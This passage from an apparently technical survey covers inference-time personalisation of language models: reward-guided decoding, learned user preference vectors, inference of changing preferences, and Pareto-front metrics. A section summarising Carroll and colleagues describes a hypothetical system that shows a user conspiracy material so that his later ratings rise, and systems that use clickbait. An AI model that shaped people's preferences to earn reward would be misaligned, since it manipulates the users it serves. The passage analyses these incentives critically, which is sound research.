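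The next table shows GPT-4's win rates against the base model when users wanted helpfulness, harmlessness and humour together, all of which were in the training data.

| Prompts | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups | Plain prompt | **70%** | 87% | 71% | 76% |
| P-Soups | PAD | 63% | 87% | **83%** | **78%** |
| HelpSteer2 | Plain prompt | **51%** | **82%** | 47% | 60% |
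| HelpSteer2 | PAD | 43% | 77% | **88%** | **69%** |

PAD's higher average comes entirely from humour. PAD did worse than the prompt on helpfulness in both sets. It also took 256 seconds to generate instead of 120, and doubled memory use to 34 gigabytes.

### Getting the reward from the base model

A reward for a written preference doesn't have to come from a second model. If c is the preference, the software can run the base model with and without c in the prompt and compare the probabilities:

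r(v|s, c) = log π_base(v|s, c) − log π_base(v|s)

The reward is positive for tokens that the preference makes more likely. The justification is DPO's rearrangement, which gives the reward as β · log(π*/π_base) plus a constant. The ideal model π* is unavailable, so the prompted base model takes its place.

Suppose a user wants an explanation for beginners. Adding this preference to the prompt raises the probability of "light" from 0.2 to 0.4, lowers that of "photons" from 0.3 to 0.1, and leaves the other tokens at a combined 0.5. The reward is the resulting change in each token's log-probability. Adding it once to the unprompted model's log-probabilities only reproduces the prompted model. Adding it twice gives "light" a probability of 0.60 and "photons" 0.025. The method amplifies the effect of the prompt, much like the contrastive signal in SyRuP.

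This method needs no training and accepts any objective a user can describe. But the reward reflects only what the base model already associates with the description. If the model responds to "dry humour" with a string of puns, amplification produces more puns.

OPAD applies this idea to one preference at a time. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, start from the prompted model and add the log-ratios of the current and previous tokens. The previous token's ratio is the same for every candidate, so it cancels, leaving

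π(v|s) ∝ π_base(v|s, c) · [π_base(v|s, c) / π_base(v|s)]^(1/β)

A Llama-3-70B model compared OPAD's responses with those from a plain prompt on requests that called for a role, such as that of an experienced researcher. It judged 400 pairs for each base model, and some were ties.

| Base model | OPAD better | Plain prompt better |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 30.3% | 22.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 56.0% | 7.5% |
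| Vicuna-13B | 46.5% | 15.3% |
| Vicuna-33B | 39.5% | 12.5% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that OPAD helps most when a model has the relevant knowledge but follows instructions imperfectly. The smallest model lacks the knowledge, and the largest already follows the prompt fairly well. Too much amplification makes responses worse. In a test on one kind of request, OPAD won 55.5% of comparisons and lost 7.3% with β = 2, but won 39.0% and lost 48.8% with β = 0.5, which amplifies more strongly. OPAD takes about twice as long per token as ordinary decoding but uses almost no extra memory, because both runs use the same model.

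### MATO: several written preferences at once

When a prompt contains several preferences, a model may follow some and neglect others. OPAD amplifies their combined effect without checking each one. MATO, which Luo and colleagues released in May 2026, computes a separate reward for each preference and changes the weights as the response develops.

For each token, the software runs the base model without any preference, with each preference cₖ alone, and with a prompt C that contains all the preferences and the user's initial weights. With four preferences, that makes six runs. It then adds up the log-ratios of the tokens written so far to get a running total Rₖ for each preference, and sets the weights to

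wₖ ∝ wₖ(initial) · exp(−Rₖ/τ)

A preference with a low total gains weight. This formula is the exact solution to a small problem, which is to minimise

w₁R₁ + … + w_K R_K + τ · KL(w ‖ w_initial)

The first part moves weight to the most neglected preference, and the second keeps the weights near the user's. RMOD also gives more weight to the neglected objective, but it doesn't use the user's weights and must compute its own iteratively.

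Suppose the initial weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the running totals are 2 and 1. With τ = 1, the value used in the experiments, the new weights are 0.46 and 0.54, so the user's main priority now has the smaller weight. With τ = 4, the new weights are 0.65 and 0.35. An initial weight of zero stays at zero.

The software next merges the prompted distributions:

π′(v|s) ∝ π_base(v|s, C) · π_base(v|s, c₁)^w₁ · … · π_base(v|s, c_K)^w_K

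The first factor keeps the text coherent. The online step then adjusts π′ in 80 rounds before choosing the token. Each round favours tokens that the current distribution makes more likely than the unprompted model does, with penalties for moving away from π′ and from the previous round's distribution. The rounds don't require running the language model again.

With the published settings, the rounds converge on a distribution proportional to π′(v|s)²/π_base(v|s). After 80 rounds, the log-probabilities have moved about 94% of the way from π′ to this limit. The limit is OPAD's rule with β = 1, applied to the merged distribution, so a single calculation could replace most of the online step. The result is also less random than ordinary sampling. If every version of the prompt gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so that the preferences make no difference to either, the limit still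 gives them 0.77 and 0.23.

The weighting rule assumes, perhaps wrongly, that equal totals mean equally satisfied preferences. A request for formal language affects many words and could build up a large total quickly, while a request for cultural inclusiveness might affect only a few. The rule would then shift weight away from formality even if the response satisfied both. To check the rewards, Luo and colleagues compared them with scores from two AI judges. The rewards ranked the preferences in the same order as the judges did in 66% to 72% of cases, so they are informative but often wrong.

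### How much MATO improves on a prompt

The main test used 945 queries from Multifaceted-Bench, each with four equally weighted preferences. GPT-4o scored every response from 1 to 5 on each preference. The table shows the share of responses that scored at least 3 on all four.

| Base model | No preferences given | Plain prompt | OPAD | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14% | 19% | 25% | **27%** |
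| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% | 31% | 36% | **39%** |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 70% | 74% | **75%** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 66% | 68% | **73%** |
| Qwen3-32B | 48% | 78% | 88% | **90%** |

On Qwen3-8B, stating the preferences in the prompt raised the share by 27 points, and MATO added another five. MATO's lead over OPAD was one point, or about nine responses, which could easily be due to chance. The average score on the same model was 4.19 for the prompt, 4.28 for OPAD and 4.30 for MATO.

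A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was stricter. Its shares on Qwen3-8B were 47% for the prompt, 50% for OPAD and 51% for MATO. On Llama-3.1-8B, they were 42% for both the prompt and MATO, and 39% for OPAD.

MATO has a clearer advantage over OPAD in answering the original question. On Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o gave average helpfulness scores of 4.06 to the prompt, 3.58 to OPAD and 4.11 to MATO. MATO also produced a better Pareto front than the prompt or OPAD when Luo and colleagues varied the weights on helpfulness and humour.

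The changing weights account for only part of the gain. On Qwen3-0.6B, keeping the initial weights throughout lowered the share of fully satisfactory responses from 27% to 26% and the average score from 2.99 to 2.88. Removing only the online step lowered them to 24% and 2.83, and making both changes lowered them to 21% and 2.73.

### REAR: choosing among prompted responses

REAR, from June 2026, uses the same log-ratio to rank responses instead of changing token probabilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, divide the reward into a part for answering the question and a part for satisfying the preference. The base model's log-probability without the preference stands for the first part, and the log-ratio stands for the second. The score of a response y to question x with preference p is

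S(y) = log π_base(y|x) + λ · [log π_base(y|x, p) − log π_base(y|x)]

With λ = 1, this is the prompted model's ordinary log-probability. Larger values give the preference more influence, and the usual setting is 20.

In their example, a user asks for enjoyable ways to study mathematics but dislikes games. Suppose a response suggesting games has a log-probability of −40 without the preference and −42 with it, while one suggesting a study group has −50 without it and −45 with it. The games response scores higher when λ = 1 (−42 against −45), but the study group response scores higher when λ = 20 (50 against −80).

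The split needs little evidence, because Zhang and colleagues define the preference part as whatever changes when the preference is added to the prompt. Testing is needed to show whether this change measures how well a response satisfies the user. They tested the score with best-of-N, using 16 responses all generated with the preference in the prompt, and with tree search, which builds responses line by line and continues from the highest-scoring lines.

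The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. PrefEval tests whether a model follows preferences from earlier in a conversation, and Ping-Pong tests role-playing. In the "Self-judged" column, the model evaluates its own 16 responses by answering whether each is good. Times are for PrefEval with stated preferences.

| Test | Plain prompt | Self-judged best of 16 | REAR best of 16 | REAR tree search |
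|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, stated preference | 67.0 | 69.0 | 74.1 | **77.7** |
| PrefEval, multiple choice | 71.5 | 74.7 | 78.2 | **78.6** |
| PrefEval, implied preference | 12.0 | 12.9 | 16.2 | **19.1** |
| Multifaceted-Bench | 75.3 | 76.1 | 76.3 | **76.8** |
| Ping-Pong (out of 5) | 2.97 | 3.01 | **3.07** | 3.03 |
| Seconds per response | **0.20** | 4.00 | 2.80 | 9.60 |

The gains on PrefEval are substantial, and REAR outperformed self-judging while using less computation. On Multifaceted-Bench, tree search improved the score by only 1.5 points while taking 48 times as long as a plain prompt. On Ping-Pong, tree search worked best at λ = 1, which gives the preference no extra influence, so the gain on that benchmark came from the search alone.

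REAR also helped when other conversation separated the preference from the question. With five intervening turns, REAR with tree search raised the score for stated preferences from 13.3 to 33.4. With 100 turns, the score rose only from 4.0 to 7.2, so the model still failed to follow the preference most of the time. Computing REAR also requires locating the preference in the conversation so that it can be removed for the comparison.

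Larger values of λ made responses follow the preference more closely but lowered their helpfulness. The content of the preference also affected accuracy on mathematics problems. With best-of-16, asking for a rigorous mathematician who checks the result gave 82.6% correct answers, while asking for a creative fiction writer gave 74.8%. A single response with no preference gave 74.6%.

### What decoding adds to a prompt

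How much changing the decoding helps depends on how far the prompt alone falls short of meeting the preferences. Luo and colleagues varied the number of preferences and measured the average score and the time per token. MATO can run the base model on its different prompts one after another or in parallel. Running them in parallel saves time but not computation.

| Preferences | Prompt score | OPAD score | MATO score | Prompt time | MATO time, sequential | MATO time, parallel |
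|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.31 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 0.06 s | 0.16 s | 0.12 s |
| 4 | 4.15 | 4.28 | 4.30 | 0.06 s | 0.24 s | 0.12 s |
| 6 | 3.51 | 3.65 | 3.88 | 0.06 s | 0.33 s | 0.13 s |
| 10 | 2.97 | 2.99 | 3.15 | 0.06 s | 0.56 s | 0.15 s |

With two preferences, MATO at least doubles the time for a gain of 0.02 points. With six, the gain is 0.37 points, which a user might notice. Luo and colleagues themselves suggest that a plain prompt may be better for two to four preferences when speed matters.

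PAD's results show that a model can drop an objective when a prompt asks for several. On HelpSteer2, prompting for humour alone beat the base model on humour 86% of the time, but prompting for helpfulness and harmlessness as well did so only 47% of the time. PAD's rate fell only from 92% to 88%, so a separate reward can help preserve an objective that prompting loses. Because PAD learns from comparisons, it can also supply information about a preference that the base model lacks, which OPAD, MATO and REAR cannot do.

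It is less clear that changing token probabilities is the best use of the extra computation. MATO runs the model six times per token, but its main comparison is with a single response from the plain prompt. Luo and colleagues did not test whether generating several prompted responses and keeping the best, or adding examples of good responses to the prompt, would work as well. Zhu and colleagues did compare OPAD with best-of-16, which used a trained reward model to select one of 16 responses. On dialogue with Vicuna-7B, best-of-16 won 36.3% of comparisons and OPAD won 25.3%, but best-of-16 needed far more computation.

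Better base models may not make these methods unnecessary. OPAD's advantage over a prompt was smaller on Vicuna-33B than on Vicuna-7B, but in MATO's test, both OPAD and MATO gained more over the prompt on Qwen3-32B than on Qwen3-8B. All these base models have 33 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current assistants. For one or two preferences that are easy to put into words, a plain prompt is the sensible starting point. Guided decoding is easier to justify when a user has many preferences or wants to adjust their balance in small steps.

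## Inferring preferences from feedback and updating them when they change

People can often tell which of two answers they prefer without being able to say why. A system can learn from those choices instead of asking for weights or a description. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) compared learning from choices with using written descriptions. They used PRISM, a dataset whose participants had each written a system prompt describing what they wanted. Responses generated from those prompts beat non-personalised ones 61.9% of the time. Responses based on five choices per participant did so 76.7% of the time, although language models made the choices in place of the participants.

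Five choices are too few to train a reward model from scratch, which typically takes thousands. The methods below therefore learn most of the model from many people's choices and learn only a short user vector from each individual's.

### Shared features with personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give user i the reward

r_i(x, y) = w_i · R(x, y)

R(x, y) is a list of B features of the response, the same for every user, and w_i is the user vector. Like a preference vector, w_i has non-negative entries that sum to one, but they weight unnamed features learned in training. PAD uses the same kind of product, but takes its weights from a written preference instead of choices.

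Training fits the features and all the user vectors together, by minimising the average over users of

−log σ(w_i · [R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)])

For a new user, the software freezes R and fits only w to that person's choices. This is a small convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global optimum.

The table shows how often each method predicted new users' choices correctly. The shared reward is a single reward model trained on everyone's choices, and VPL is an earlier method described below.

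| Dataset | Choices per new user | Shared reward | VPL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | **93.3%** |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 60.0% | 62.1% | **66.2%** |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | **71.0%** |

The PersonalLLM users are simulated, and in this setting each mostly follows one of ten existing reward models. The other two datasets contain real people's choices, from 20 new annotators on Reddit summaries and 643 new users on PRISM.

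*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) later found no such advantage on PersonalLLM, reporting 88.6% for LoRe on new users and 90.5% for the shared reward. The set-ups evidently differed, because the untrained starting model scored 58.9% in this experiment and 76.1% in the original. LoRe's lead therefore seems to depend on the set-up.

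PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, has almost the same form:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i · φ(x, y)

Here the entries of the user vector λ_i can be negative. If one feature measures how elaborate a response is, a user who likes short answers can have a weight of −1 on it. LoRe would need a separate feature for brevity.

Suppose the features are elaborateness and formality, and the user vector is (−1, 0.5). A long formal response with features (2, 1) gets a reward of −1.5, and a short formal one with (−1, 1) gets 1.5. The model predicts that this user will choose the short one 95% of the time.

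The choices do not determine the features and weights uniquely. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all the rewards unchanged, as do many other paired changes to the features and weights. A stored user vector is therefore usable only with the features it was fitted to, and retraining the features would require refitting every user's vector. PReF makes training more stable by starting from a matrix factorisation of the recorded choices and penalising large weights.

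Learning the features this way requires several people to judge the same pairs of responses. Few datasets have this overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues relied mostly on users simulated by language models. GPT-4 labelled the resulting features, and some of its labels matched traits built into the simulated users, such as "Informal vs. Formal". On PRISM, with 40 choices per user, using more than six features brought little improvement.

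### Asking informative questions

A new user's time is limited, so PReF chooses the comparisons that it expects to teach it most. Let d be the difference between the features of two responses. After a series of questions with differences d₁, d₂ and so on, the software computes the matrix

H = cI + p₁(1 − p₁)d₁d₁ᵀ + p₂(1 − p₂)d₂d₂ᵀ + …

I is the identity matrix, c is a constant from the penalty on large weights, and p_s is the current model's probability for one of the two answers to question s. H measures how much the answers have revealed about each direction in feature space. The next question is the one with the largest dᵀH⁻¹d, which measures how uncertain the predicted reward difference still is.

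Suppose c = 0.5 and a user has answered ten questions about pairs that differed by 1 in elaborateness and not at all in formality. The user chose the more elaborate response five times, so the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The entry of H for elaborateness is 0.5 + 10 · 0.25 = 3, and the entry for formality is still 0.5. Another question about elaborateness would score 1/3, and one about formality would score 2, so PReF asks about formality. The factor p(1 − p) also reduces the weight of predictable questions, so one with a 95% likely answer adds only about a fifth as much to H as one with two equally likely answers.

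PReF uses guided generation to write two responses that differ in the chosen direction, so it doesn't have to find a suitable pair in a dataset. Fifteen questions selected this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using features learned entirely from simulated users. After making 15 choices each, the volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's usual one in 67% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

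### VPL: an encoder for past choices

A neural network can compute a new user's vector directly, instead of the vector being fitted separately for each user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan et al., 2024) trains an encoder that takes a person's past comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a user vector z. The reward model then takes the text and a sample of z and outputs the reward r(x, y, z).

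The encoder's output is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² for each entry of z. A wide distribution means that the choices have revealed little about the user. Training maximises

E[log P(y_w preferred to y_l | x, z)] − κ · KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards correct predictions. The second, with weight κ, keeps the encoder's distribution q close to a default p, in which every entry has mean 0 and variance 1. This discourages the encoder from memorising individual users.

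For a language-model assistant, Poddar and colleagues imagine a new user answering two to eight questions from a fixed survey. They tested this on UltraFeedback-P, a dataset in which each simulated user chooses between responses by one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two types of user and a Llama 2 reward model, VPL predicted 76.4% of choices correctly, compared with 47.2% for a reward model shared by all users. However, they had removed the comparisons on which both types agreed, so a shared model could hardly beat chance.

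With a GPT-2 reward model, VPL still beat the shared reward when a quarter of the survey answers were reversed, and longer surveys made it more robust. VPL can also select informative questions, which halved the number needed in simulated control tasks, but this was not tested on language models.

VPL's encoder is quick to use but may not improve much with additional user choices. On PReF's simulated users, responses selected with VPL beat non-personalised ones 78% of the time after five choices, and 80% after both ten and twenty. PReF's rates were 77%, 83% and 85%. LoRe's accuracy also kept rising with more examples, while VPL's changed little.

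### Posterior collapse and the swap-guided method

VPL's reward model can learn to ignore z. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the encoder then produces the same distribution for every user. This is called posterior collapse, and it reduces VPL to a single reward model shared by all users.

They trace it to two causes. Choices between long texts are noisy and hard to compress, so z is unreliable during training. The reward model also sees the full prompt and response, which explain many choices without information about the user. Once z has no effect on the predictions, only the KL term acts on the encoder, and it pulls every user towards the default distribution.

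The KL term probably does not start the collapse. With κ = 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical value in the experiments, giving one entry of z a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds only about 0.000007 to the loss. Predicting a 50% chance for each of two responses gives a loss of 0.69, so even a slight improvement in prediction would outweigh the penalty for an informative z.

Their remedy comes from an experiment with an imaginary user who always makes the opposite choice. When VPL worked, reversing a user's choices reversed the sign of μ and left the variances unchanged. When it collapsed, neither changed. Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) therefore adds a loss that rewards this mirror pattern:

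½ · [1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)] + η · ½ · [1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)]

Here ℓ is the list of log-variances, cos is the cosine similarity between two lists, and η balances the two parts. The first part is 0 when the two means point in opposite directions and 1 when they are the same, so it always penalizes an encoder that gives everyone the same nonzero mean.

SPL also transforms the normal distribution into a more flexible one. It splits the encoder's remaining output into a part that reverses when the choices are reversed and a part that stays the same. The first part shifts the distribution and the second stretches it. Finally, SPL gives z less influence on the reward when z is uncertain.

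The table shows the accuracy on UltraFeedback-P with a Llama 3.1 8B reward model.

| Method | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| SPL | **63.7%** | **62.2%** |

With four types, VPL collapsed at every κ that Kim and Kim tried, and SPL never did. With two types, about 91% of the entries of VPL's z varied between users, but VPL was no more accurate than the shared reward, so avoiding collapse is not enough to make z useful. SPL's improvement with two types was also only about one point. Training SPL took less than 1% more computing time than training VPL.

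VPL's large advantage in the original test did not reappear here. The shared reward's accuracy of 62.6% suggests that this version of the data included more comparisons on which the user types agreed, and a user vector helps less with those.

### Written profiles and prompt-dependent weights

A user vector is compact but hard to read or correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind REAR) instead train a reward model, *P-GenRM*, to turn a person's choices into a written persona and a scoring rubric suited to the current request. The rubric is not limited to a fixed list of objectives and can score qualities such as "Philosophical Engagement" and "Sensitivity".

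The method also groups similar users, so a new user with few recorded choices can benefit from other people's choices. On average, it scored about 2.3% higher than earlier methods. Combining several scoring schemes for the same user with the preferences of similar users added about 3%. This kind of reward model is better suited to ranking finished responses, because writing a rubric and an evaluation for every candidate token would be very slow.

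Preference Orchestrator makes the weights depend on the prompt. A question about medication could get more weight on harmlessness than a request for a limerick. This suits priorities that vary between requests, but a system that uses only the prompt will give two people the same weights if they ask the same thing.

### Stated changes and inferred changes

When a user states new weights, the software doesn't need to infer them. It replaces α, and the next token reflects the change. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) illustrates this with an agent playing a puzzle game. The agent started with equal weights on dropping pieces quickly and making combinations. Halfway through a 1,000-step run, the researchers moved all the weight to rotating pieces, and the agent rotated them much more often without retraining. They judged this by watching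 one run, and the agent was not a language model.

When a user doesn't mention that their preferences have changed, the software has to infer the change from their choices, and a single choice is weak evidence. Suppose the software considers three preference vectors equally likely, each listing the weight on helpfulness and then the weight on harmlessness. The user then chooses a response that scores 1 point lower on helpfulness and 2 points higher on harmlessness than the rejected one, a difference of (−1, +2). Bayes' rule multiplies each vector's current probability by the probability of that choice under that vector, then rescales the results to sum to one.

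| Preference vector | Weighted difference | Probability of the choice | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The user probably cares more about harmlessness than initially estimated, but all three vectors are still plausible. Their average, weighted by their updated probabilities, shifts modestly from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.43, 0.57).

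### Why a long history slows adaptation

Suppose the user makes ten choices that favour helpfulness, each with a difference of (+2, −1). The user's priorities then change, and every later choice has a difference of (−1, +2). The next table gives the beliefs in (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8), in that order.

For the middle column, the software assumes that preferences never change. For the last column, it assumes a 10% chance of change before each choice, so it first moves 10% of each vector's probability to the other two vectors, split equally, and then applies Bayes' rule as before.

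| Choices so far | No change possible | 10% chance of change per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for helpfulness | 0.93, 0.07, 0.00 | 0.77, 0.18, 0.05 |
| then 1 for harmlessness | 0.89, 0.11, 0.00 | 0.58, 0.26, 0.16 |
| then 3 for harmlessness | 0.77, 0.23, 0.01 | 0.27, 0.34, 0.39 |
| then 10 for harmlessness | 0.12, 0.76, 0.12 | 0.06, 0.21, 0.74 |

If inference doesn't allow for changes in preference, ten choices each way suggest that the user wants a balance. The software then needs 18 choices for harmlessness before (0.2, 0.8) becomes the most likely preference vector, and a longer history would delay it further. Allowing for change reduces the number of choices needed to three.

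The faster method is also more sensitive to chance. When the difference is (−1, +2), a user whose vector is still (0.8, 0.2) will choose the more harmless response about 40% of the time. One such choice lowers the probability that the faster method assigns to the correct vector from 0.77 to 0.58, while the method that assumes no change lowers it only from 0.93 to 0.89. The probability that the faster method assigns to (0.8, 0.2) also stays below 0.80, however many consistent choices the user makes.

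The best setting depends on how often preferences change. A 10% chance per choice is probably much too high for lasting changes, since large shifts followed fewer than a fifth of the life events in the HorizonBench survey. It could be too low for priorities that vary from one request to the next. A system could keep two estimates, one for lasting preferences and one for the current conversation.

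### T-POP: learning during use

LoRe, PReF and VPL normally collect choices before personalisation begins. T-POP collects them during use and guides a frozen language model with what it has learned so far. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T-POP*, start with an untrained reward model r. For each request, the base model writes two responses. In the first, the software always picks the token v with the highest

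π_base(v|s) + ω · r(s, v)

Here ω is the guidance strength. Decoding the second response adds a bonus for tokens whose effect on the reward is uncertain, given the comparisons already made. The bonus serves the same purpose as PReF's choice of questions, but it acts at every token. The user picks one of the two responses, and the software retrains the small reward model while the old version keeps serving requests.

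T-POP was tested on three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-4o simulated users who wanted creative, verbose, concise or uplifting responses. Most of the improvement came within 20 rounds, and scores peaked after 40 to 60. A separate reward model scored T-POP's responses 14.7% higher on average than those of Amulet, a decoding method that needs no training. With Llama 3.1 8B, the two scored almost equally.

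One robustness test suggests that some of the improvement in these scores comes from something other than learning what the simulated user wanted. With all the feedback correct, the average score was 0.656, compared with 0.451 for an untrained reward model. With half the answers reversed at random, the feedback should have carried no information about the user, but the score was still 0.610. Even with 90% reversed, it was 0.493.

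T-POP is designed for a new user whose preferences stay the same. Its loss gives old comparisons the same weight as recent ones. In one test, Qu and colleagues reversed 60% of the answers in the last third of 100 rounds, and the score did not fall. They present this as resilience to noise, but it would also delay T-POP's response to a real change in preferences. They leave long-term shifts to future work.

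A simple modification would be to give older comparisons less weight. If each comparison counted 0.9 times as much as the next one, the whole history would count at most ten times as much as the latest comparison. The reward model would then adapt faster but be noisier, as in the example above.

### Dynamic Preference Inference

In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) use Dynamic Preference Inference to handle changing priorities. They train an agent that maintains a probability distribution over preference weights, updates it from recent experience, and acts on the weights it infers. An encoder produces the distribution, as in VPL, and they train the encoder together with the agent's decision-making.

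They tested it on queueing problems, mazes and continuous control, where events changed which objectives mattered. After these changes, it performed better than agents with fixed weights and agents that adjusted their weights by a simple rule. None of these tasks involved a language model. The agent also learned from a separate reward for each objective, whereas an assistant would have to rely on comparisons, follow-up requests and other user signals, which are sparser and harder to interpret.

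### When different choices do not mean different preferences

All these updating methods treat a change in someone's choices as evidence about their preferences, but the person may simply have learned something. A beginner might choose short explanations at first, then switch to longer ones after finding that they prevent mistakes, even though the beginner's goal of understanding the subject hasn't changed.

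In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study mathematically how an observer can infer the aims of someone whose decisions improve with practice. They prove that some methods can recover those aims under certain assumptions about how the person learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

A user may also have no preference until they learn about the options. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for assistants, includes preferences that form only when the assistant brings up relevant information. It also includes preferences that cannot be met, such as one for a colour that is out of stock, so the assistant has to find out what the user would accept instead. In both cases, the user's next choice depends on what the assistant has just said.

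### Assistants that cause the changes they follow

If an assistant can affect what people want, following their preferences more closely does not always help them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function depend on a mental state θ, which the system's actions can change. The same action can then be good under one state's reward function and bad under another's.

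In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. Bob initially rates this at −100, but seeing the material turns him into a believer, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 if the system leaves him alone. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step would therefore convert him, even though he didn't want this at the start.

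A shorter planning horizon removes this particular incentive, because a system that plans only one step ahead counts only the −100. But it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses trust later, so the same system would choose it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

They then compare eight ways to decide whose judgement should count.

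| What the system maximises | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The person's rating at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| The person's final rating of everything | Ignores earlier objections completely |
| The rating by the person's initial preferences | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Ratings by the preferences people would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences |
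| Current ratings, with no influence on preferences allowed | May leave almost nothing the system can do |
| Only the next rating | Still allows clickbait and limits what the system can achieve |
| Ratings by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| Outcomes that every possible set of preferences rates at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

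Acting on a person's initial preferences can change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and he comes to want to stop. The system would keep encouraging him because it still uses his initial preferences.

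The last rule in the table is the most cautious. It allows influence only if the person would approve of it both before and after. In Bob's case it rules out showing him the material, because he would object under his original preferences. But applying the rule also requires defining what would happen if the system did nothing, which is hard for an assistant that someone uses every day.

Reward-guided decoding usually scores only the current response, so it has no direct incentive to change a user's preferences over months. Developers could introduce one if they chose the method for updating preference estimates by measuring long-term satisfaction. A feedback loop can also arise without any such incentive. Suppose an assistant overestimates how much a user likes humour and gives mostly funny responses. The user gets used to them and starts to choose them, which seems to confirm the estimate.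 T-POP generates both responses that the user compares, so the user's choices reveal little about styles it never offers.

Showing users the inferred weights and asking before making a lasting change would make such drift easier to notice, but it would not settle which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both preferences are explicit, so better inference would not resolve the conflict. The assistant follows Alice's current wishes if it always replaces the old vector with the new one, and enforces her earlier wishes if it lets her lock the vector.

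## Measuring how closely the output follows the preference vector

When the preference vector changes, the text should change in the direction the user asked for. PARM, UniARM and CAGE all tested this in roughly the same way, on a safety task that Lin and colleagues used for PARM. The task uses PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset of questions and answers with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The test prompts are meant to elicit harmful answers, so the two objectives often conflict.

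In PARM's version of the evaluation, each method responds to 1,500 test prompts at eleven preference vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, for a total of 16,500 responses per method. Two existing reward models score the responses, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The average scores at each vector give one point for plotting the Pareto front, and two numbers summarise the results.

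### Hypervolume and mean inner product

Hypervolume (HV) measures how much of the reward space a method's results cover. With two objectives, each result and a fixed reference point are opposite corners of a rectangle, and HV is the total area the rectangles cover. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes, and HV is the total volume they cover.

Mean inner product (MIP) is the average weighted reward over the N preference vectors tested:

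MIP = (α⁽¹⁾ · q⁽¹⁾ + … + α⁽ᴺ⁾ · q⁽ᴺ⁾) / N

Here q⁽ⁱ⁾ lists the average rewards obtained with preference vector α⁽ⁱ⁾. Higher is better for both measures.

The table shows an invented example with two vectors and the reference point (0, 0). In the last column, the method produces the same two results but assigns them to the wrong vectors.

| | Correct assignment | Swapped assignment |
|---|---|---|
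| Rewards with α = (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Rewards with α = (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |
| HV | 4 | 4 |
| MIP | 2.5 | 1 |

The rectangles have areas of 2 and 3 and overlap by 1, so HV is 4 in both columns. MIP is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 with the correct assignment and (1 + 1)/2 = 1 after the swap. HV therefore shows which trade-offs a method can produce, but not whether the preference vector selects the right one.

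MIP detects the swap, but it also rises when responses get better overall. A method that returned (2.6, 2.6) for every preference vector would have an MIP of 2.6 and an HV of 6.76. It would beat the method in the table on both measures, even though its output would not depend on the user's preferences.

### Shifts, scales and reference points

MIP depends on the zero point of the reward models' scales. Adding 10 to every reward adds 10 to every MIP, because the weights sum to one. This changes the percentage improvement of one method over another, even though the difference between their MIPs stays the same. Lin and colleagues report that PARM raised MIP from GenARM's 0.80 to 2.59, an increase of 223.8%. If both reward models had given scores ten points higher, the same improvement would have been 17%.

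Rescaling one objective can change which method has the higher MIP. Suppose a competitor to the method in the table gets rewards of (3, 1) with α = (1, 0) and (1, 1.5) with α = (0, 1). Its MIP is 2.25, below the 2.5 of the method in the table. If the first reward model's scores were twice as large, the competitor's MIP would be 3.75, above the other method's 3.5.

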